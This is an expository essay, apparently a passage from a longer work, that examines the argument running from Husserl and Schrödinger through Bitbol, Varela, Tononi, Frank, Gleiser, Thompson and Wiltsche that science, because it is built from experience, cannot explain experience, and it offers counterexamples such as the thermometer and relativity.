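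In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would identify the brain activity behind consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded and gave Chalmers the wine in 2023, at a conference in New York where the consortium presented its early results. Chalmers could have lost the bet and kept his view of the hard problem, because he expects basic laws to link brain activity to experience, and the discovery Koch hoped for would have identified one of those laws.

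## The argument that science is itself a product of mind, 1936 to the present

Koch and Chalmers disagreed about how much brain research would explain, but both treated consciousness as one more thing for scientists to investigate. Some philosophers and scientists think this is a mistake. They point out that we learn nothing from a brain scan until somebody looks at it, so everything we know about brains comes through experience. In their view, we should not expect science to explain the experience it depends on. The German philosopher Edmund Husserl gave this argument its best-known form in the 1930s.

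### The garb of ideas

Husserl founded phenomenology, which studies experience from the point of view of the person who has it. In *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology* (1936), he traced modern physics back to the measuring of land. Surveyors work with roughly straight edges and roughly square corners, and over time they learn to make them more exact. Geometers imagined the end of this process, a perfectly straight line, which nobody has ever seen. People who reason correctly about perfect lines all reach the same answers, whereas people who judge by eye often disagree.

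Galileo inherited geometry and described nature in its terms. Warmth, colour and sound have no shape, but he could deal with them indirectly by finding something measurable that varies with them, such as the length of a string, which varies with its pitch. Husserl called the result a "garb of ideas" that fits the everyday world closely. He valued it because it lets us replace rough predictions with much better ones, but he complained that we mistake what the equations describe for the real world, and come to regard the colours and sounds we live among as only its effects on us.

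Husserl called the everyday world the "lifeworld". It is where scientists read their dials and argue with their colleagues, and where they first learned what "straight" and "warm" mean. According to Bitbol's *Is Consciousness primary?* (2008), Husserl thought it absurd in principle to account for experience by means of objects that scientists had arrived at by starting from experience.

Scientists probably did get many of their concepts in roughly this way, but a concept can apply far beyond where people acquired it. In 1846 astronomers used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must be, and found Neptune close to that spot. Somebody still had to look through a telescope, as Husserl could point out, but that concerns how we know Neptune exists and does not limit what the theory of gravity can explain.

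### Schrödinger's missing observer

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who formulated the basic equation of quantum mechanics, came to a similar view. In *Mind and Matter* (1958), he wrote that we make nature easier to understand by leaving out the person who is trying to understand it. We step back into the role of a spectator, and what remains looks like a world that exists by itself. He called this "objectivation". He thought the confusion starts when we forget that we have done this, look for the mind inside that picture of the world, usually in a head, and fail to find it.

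Schrödinger used yellow light as an example. Physicists describe it as an electromagnetic wave with a length of about 590 billionths of a metre, but a suitable mixture of red and green light, which need not contain any waves of that length, looks exactly the same. Schrödinger argued that nothing in the physicist's picture of light waves accounts for the sensation of yellow. He also argued that instruments do not free scientists from their senses, because we learn nothing from a record that nobody reads. He quoted an ancient fragment of Democritus, in which the intellect declares that colour and sweetness are mere appearance and that only atoms and empty space are real. The senses answer that the intellect gets its evidence from them, so it defeats itself by discrediting them.

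Physiologists can explain why the two lights match. The eye has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, and both lights affect all three in the same way, so the brain receives the same signals. Schrödinger had done research on colour and knew this explanation well, but he argued that it leaves out how yellow looks.

Schrödinger's account of why the mind is missing is less convincing. A doctor who examines Ann's burned hand leaves herself out of her notes, but she can write that Ann is in pain, and another doctor could record the first doctor's pain in the same way. So leaving out the spectator does not remove every mind from the picture. The notes don't explain why the burn hurts, but we need a further argument to show that nobody could add an explanation. Schrödinger believed, as the Hindu Upanishads teach, that there is really only one mind, but nothing in his account of objectivation requires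 this.

### Training people to describe experience

In 1996 the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela proposed a research method called "neurophenomenology" as a remedy for the hard problem. Trained people carefully describe their experience while researchers record their brain activity, and each kind of evidence helps to correct the other. Varela described lived experience as "where we start from and where all must link back to".

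Antoine Lutz, Varela and two colleagues reported an early test in 2002. Participants stared at a screen of random dots until the dots changed to a pattern that contained a hidden three-dimensional shape, and they pressed a button when they saw it. They then said what had been going on in their minds just before the shape appeared, using categories they had worked out themselves in practice sessions, such as steadily ready, ready but a little distracted, and caught in the middle of another thought.

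Brain responses to the same picture vary a great deal from one trial to the next, and researchers usually average out the differences. Lutz and his colleagues instead sorted the recordings by the state of mind people had reported. Before the shape appeared, electrodes over the front of the head picked up patterns of synchronised activity that differed with the state of mind and were stable over several recordings. The state of mind also affected how people performed and how their brains responded to the shape.

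Averaging would have hidden these patterns, so the method was useful. But a strong reductionist would also expect people's reports to correlate with differences in their brains. Being ready is largely a matter of attention, which neuroscientists can hope to explain in the usual way. The study also had only a few participants, and training people to describe their experience may change the experience itself.

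### How scientists stopped relying on the skin

Michel Bitbol, a French philosopher of science who took up Varela's programme, used the history of the thermometer to show how scientists make an objective quantity out of experience. At first, people judged heat by touch and by a jumble of observations, such as the colour of glowing metal, the melting and boiling of materials, and the way liquids swell as they warm. They hardly distinguished heat from temperature, or either from the feeling of warmth. If someone said "this liquid is hot" because it felt hot, others could dispute the claim by pointing to other evidence.

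Then people put liquids in glass tubes and marked their levels when water froze and when it boiled. By touch we can tell that the soup is hotter than the bath, but we often can't tell which of two warm things is warmer. A thermometer lets us put them in order. People still relied on their senses, but they used sight instead of touch, because people who look at the same mark nearly always agree about where it is.

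Later, scientists learned to tell heat from temperature. The heat an object gains is its heat capacity times its rise in temperature, so the heat that warms a kilogram of water by one degree warms a kilogram of iron by about nine. Scientists could then explain why touch is an unreliable guide to temperature. A metal door handle feels colder than the wooden door, though both are at room temperature, because the metal draws heat from the hand faster. How warm a thing feels also depends on the state of the person's body.

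Eventually, "I feel hot" no longer counted as a claim about temperature. It doesn't conflict with a thermometer that reads 5°C, since the speaker may have a fever. But a claim that the room is hotter than the boiling point of alcohol, about 78°C, does contradict that reading. Bitbol borrowed an image from Ludwig Wittgenstein and compared reports of feeling to cogwheels that turn without moving the rest of the machine. When physicists matched temperature with the energy of molecules, they were explaining the quantity that thermometers measure, which had long excluded the feeling of warmth.

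He thinks dualists and reductionists both misread this result. Dualists mistake two kinds of statement for two kinds of thing. Reductionists notice that physics can correct what people say about their feelings, and infer that feelings must reduce to something physical. Both forget that scientists made the separation themselves and still depend on perception whenever they read an instrument.

### Two conclusions

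The argument that runs through Husserl, Schrödinger and Bitbol is roughly this:

1. Scientists reach objective knowledge by starting from what people experience and setting aside whatever people cannot agree on.
2. How an experience feels to the person who has it is among the things they set aside.
3. So objective knowledge starts from experience, but does not include how experience feels.
4. A theory cannot explain what scientists set aside in order to build it.
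5. So no objective theory can explain experience.

Most reductionists can accept that knowledge starts from experience, since they learned about brains through observation. The conclusion that science cannot explain experience depends on step 4, and the thermometer is a counterexample to that step. Scientists built the theory of heat by setting aside how things feel to the touch, and the theory now explains a good deal about those feelings, including why a door handle feels colder than the door.

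Bitbol could fall back on a narrower claim, that the theory of heat predicts when we will feel cold but doesn't explain why cold feels like anything. This is plausible, but because of an argument from Chalmers rather than the history of the thermometer. The theory describes only how things are arranged and what they do, and Chalmers argued that this is never enough to explain experience. If he is right, physics cannot explain experience, however physicists came by their concepts, and if he is wrong, the history gives us no separate reason to think that physics will fail. The history does help explain why physics describes only structure, because structure is what people can still agree on after they have set aside everything else.

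Bitbol also stresses that science depends on experience throughout, not only at the start, because theorists still make judgements and experimenters still look at things. But depending on something doesn't prevent us from explaining it. Biologists need their eyes to use a microscope, and they know a great deal about how eyes work.

### From colours to quantum fields

Bitbol offers five more arguments. The most important one develops Husserl's observation that we see physical things only from one side at a time. We see the front of a house and expect it to have a back, but we might walk round and find that it is part of a film set. Later experience can't similarly show that a present pain didn't exist. Bitbol therefore calls experience "absolute". Physical properties such as electric charge, by contrast, consist in relations to other things. He finds it utterly implausible that anyone could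 explain something absolute in terms of relations.

This is close to the reasoning of Chalmers and Strawson, but Bitbol rejects their suggestion that matter has a hidden nature. He calls it circular because they describe that nature as something like experience. It would be circular if they claimed to have explained experience by something else, but panpsychists treat experience as basic.

He also thinks that people who say everything is structure, including consciousness, have turned a choice of method into a claim about what exists. The charge is fair, but Husserl's side takes a similar step. Perhaps nobody can be wrong that they are in pain now, but it doesn't follow that pain has no hidden structure. The smell of coffee seems simple, though the signals from the nose that produce it are complicated.

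Bitbol also argues from the history of colour research. Two centuries ago, people could have said that colour is wavelength, but wavelength is a poor match for the colours people see, as Schrödinger's yellow light shows. James Clerk Maxwell improved the match by describing colours as combinations of three primaries. Physiologists then found three kinds of cell in the eye, cells in the brain that respond to particular colours, and a further brain area whose activity matches the colours people report even more closely. Bitbol says that the match improved at each stage, but nobody came any nearer to explaining how activity in these cells could give rise to an experience of red. He compares scientists who expect this research to solve the hard problem to someone who hopes to reach the horizon by walking. The comparison only illustrates his view, and although the record fits that view, it would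 look the same if experience were a brain process.

Bitbol cites people who see a colour when they hear a word as evidence against functionalism. Hearing and seeing have different functions, yet the experience of colour is the same, and the same brain area becomes active. He infers that function doesn't determine what an experience is like. A functionalist can answer that hearing and seeing lead to a single state, which has the same effects however it arose.

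He also notes that electrically stimulating the brain can make someone see colours, and that asking someone to imagine a colour changes their brain activity. So influence seems to run in both directions, which he thinks undermines the idea that the brain comes first. But hearing a request and imagining a colour presumably involve brain processes too, so a physicalist would expect both results.

Bitbol's argument from anaesthesia should worry researchers looking for the brain activity behind consciousness, because they mostly have to rely on what people report. As the dose of one class of drugs rises, people lose their abilities one at a time. First they feel less pain but can still talk and remember. Then they answer questions but remember nothing afterwards. At higher doses they stop responding, but their later reactions show that events during the anaesthesia left some trace. With another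 class of drugs, patients pressed a lever and reported pain during anaesthesia but had no memory of it later. So someone who gives no report may still be having experiences. This makes it harder to tell when people are conscious, but it doesn't suggest that consciousness has a source outside the brain.

The last argument is that physics no longer supplies the solid matter from which consciousness is supposed to emerge. In standard quantum mechanics, a particle's position and velocity are results of measurements, and nobody can measure both precisely at once. Bitbol repeats a physicist's remark that particles exist the way rainbows do, which depend on the sun, the rain and where the viewer stands. On his reading, quantum mechanics predicts the results of what we do and does not describe a world apart from us. This reading is respectable, but on others quantum mechanics does describe such a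 world. Bitbol himself criticises the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, who trace consciousness to quantum events inside nerve cells, for relying on one interpretation among many.

### Whether the problem can disappear

Bitbol claims only that experience comes first in our lives and in our methods. He says his arguments are all negative and do not show that experience comes first in what exists, or that mind and matter are two aspects of one thing, as Spinoza held.

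Bitbol advises scientists not to identify experiences with brain processes in their research, but he doesn't try to prove that the identity is false. Weak reductionists can therefore accept almost everything he says.

Bitbol proposes that we change our attitude to the question. Scientists don't usually try to explain why there is a universe at all, and he thinks they should likewise stop asking why there is experience of a universe, because every inquiry takes experience for granted. He thinks they should put as much effort into refining descriptions of experience, through meditation or careful interviews, as they put into measuring brains. He cites research on whether people with epilepsy can learn to notice the first signs of a seizure. In quantum mechanics, he says, physicists agree on how to predict results that they cannot separate from the apparatus, and people could reach a similar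 agreement about experiences that they cannot separate from the person who has them. He thinks the hard problem would not arise if we adopted this attitude.

It may be sensible not to ask why there is any experience at all, but this doesn't address smaller versions of the hard problem. An anaesthetist can respect Ann's descriptions as much as Bitbol would like and still want to know why Ann feels pain at one dose and nothing at a higher one. Her question still seems to make sense after we correct the mistake that Bitbol describes.

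### Misplaced objectivity

Tononi shares Bitbol's starting point but not his conclusion. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021), Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, with Tononi as senior author, complain that scientists confuse an objective method with an objective subject matter. They accept behaviour, abilities and brain activity as useful evidence, but call it a fallacy to assume that science can account only for things that are themselves objective. They argue that scientists should explain, in physical terms, what experience is like for the person who has it.

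Schrödinger's argument obscures the fact that a statement about something subjective can be objectively true or false. "Ann is in pain" is such a statement, and other people can find evidence for it. Scientists can study pain as long as they keep their own preferences out of their results.

If such a theory succeeded, it would refute the claim that a science that starts from experience can never explain it. Ellia and colleagues use integrated information theory to match features of an experience with features of a system's causes and effects. For example, what we see seems spread out, with regions that touch, overlap and contain one another, and they argue that a grid of connected nerve cells can specify a structure with matching relations. This may explain why seeing has its layout, but Bitbol could say that they have matched one structure with another without explaining the experience itself.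 So their distinction removes one reason for thinking that an objective explanation is impossible, though they still have to provide the explanation.

### The world before minds

The astrophysicist Adam Frank, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson, who had written a book with Varela, brought the argument to a wider audience in *The Blind Spot* (2024). The title refers to the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which has no light-sensitive cells, though we don't notice the gap. The three think that scientists similarly overlook experience, although it makes science possible. They apply Husserl's argument to several sciences and to time. Clocks measure time very precisely, but they argue that we know what clocks measure only because we have experienced time passing. In their view, physicalism is a philosophical interpretation of science, not one of its findings.

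Their title suggests a reply. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered the eye's blind spot by experiment. Anyone can repeat it by closing the left eye, looking steadily at a mark on the wall and moving a coin slowly to the right until it vanishes. Mariotte used his own eyesight to discover a gap in it. Similarly, people who study perception have to rely on perception, and people who study brains have to use their own, but this does no harm as long as one observation can correct another. The circularity would be a problem only if they were trying to prove that perception is reliable to somebody who doubted all of it.

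Frank, Gleiser and Thompson could answer that they object only to treating the physical description as the whole truth, not to studying brains. They describe a "strange loop", in which the universe produced us and everything we know about the universe comes through our experience. They don't want to put either mind or matter first.

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux had already asked, in *After Finitude* (2006), what people who tie the world to experience can say about the time before there was any experience. Scientists use radioactive decay to date the Earth's formation to about 4.5 billion years ago, long before there was life on it. Philosophers in Husserl's tradition may say that this is true for us, meaning that everyone who examines the evidence properly will agree on it. Meillassoux thought that this changes the geologist's claim, which is that the Earth formed then whether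 or not anybody would ever exist to find out.

One reply is that experience comes first in the order in which we learn things, not in the order in which they happened. We find a fossil before we know about the dinosaur, but the dinosaur came first. Anyone who gives this reply can keep Bitbol's claim about method but concedes a great deal to reductionists, because experience may still have arisen late in the history of the universe and have a physical explanation. Unless panpsychists are right, experience began at some point, and it is reasonable to ask what changed.

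### Observers, clocks and the ether

The philosopher Harald Wiltsche has defended Husserl's approach with examples from physics. In *Consciousness is the hidden architecture behind fundamental and quantum physics*, he rejects the popular idea that an objective description is one without observers. Physicists call a description objective if it holds for all observers. Suppose two marks lie beside a ruler at 3 and 7 centimetres. If we slide the ruler along by 2 centimetres, they lie at 1 and 5, but they are still 4 centimetres apart.

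In relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about distances and times, but they agree on a combination of the two. Suppose that, measured from Earth, two events are 5 years apart in time and 3 light years apart in space. Someone who travels from one event to the other at three fifths of the speed of light is present at both, so she measures no distance between them, and her clock shows 4 years. Each observer gets 16 by squaring the time and subtracting the square of the distance, since 25 − 9 = 16 and 16 − 0 = 16.

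Wiltsche compares this with looking at a coffee cup. We see only one side, but we expect to see a handle from another angle. We take the cup to be one object because the different views fit together. He concludes that physics presupposes the structure of experience that Husserl studied.

The comparison with relativity is a good way to understand objectivity, and it corrects the idea that physicists have a view from nowhere. But an observer in relativity is only a way of assigning times and places to events, and doesn't need a mind. Clocks on navigation satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, as relativity predicts, even though nobody is on board. The theory requires different points of view to fit together, but they don't have to be anyone's experience.

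In October 2026, Wiltsche and Archer opened *Consciousness research is ready for its Einstein moment* with an oddity in what people say about machines. Those who think the mind is nothing but a mechanism in the brain are often the most optimistic about AI, while many who resist this view are quick to say that whatever a machine does is "merely computation". According to Wiltsche and Archer, both sides assume that to reduce something is to identify it with a mechanism, and they disagree only about whether a mechanism is enough to produce consciousness.

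This is a fair description of much of the public debate and of weak reductionists. It fits Chalmers less well, because he does not object to scientists looking for mechanisms and doubts only that finding one would explain experience.

Wiltsche and Archer follow Einstein's example. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light must travel through a medium, the ether, as sound travels through air, but their experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. In 1905 Einstein asked how observers in relative motion measure times and distances, and found that he didn't need the ether. If a mechanism that produces consciousness is just as unnecessary, scientists should stop looking for one and ask again what they mean by reducing consciousness.

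Einstein's example sets a high standard, however. His theory accounted for the failed experiments and predicted effects that physicists later confirmed, so giving up the ether left them with fewer unanswered questions. Nobody has a theory of consciousness that does without mechanisms and can explain, for instance, why one drug takes away pain while another takes away only the memory of it. Physicists could drop the ether because they had no direct evidence that it existed, whereas doctors routinely change what people experience by acting on the brain.
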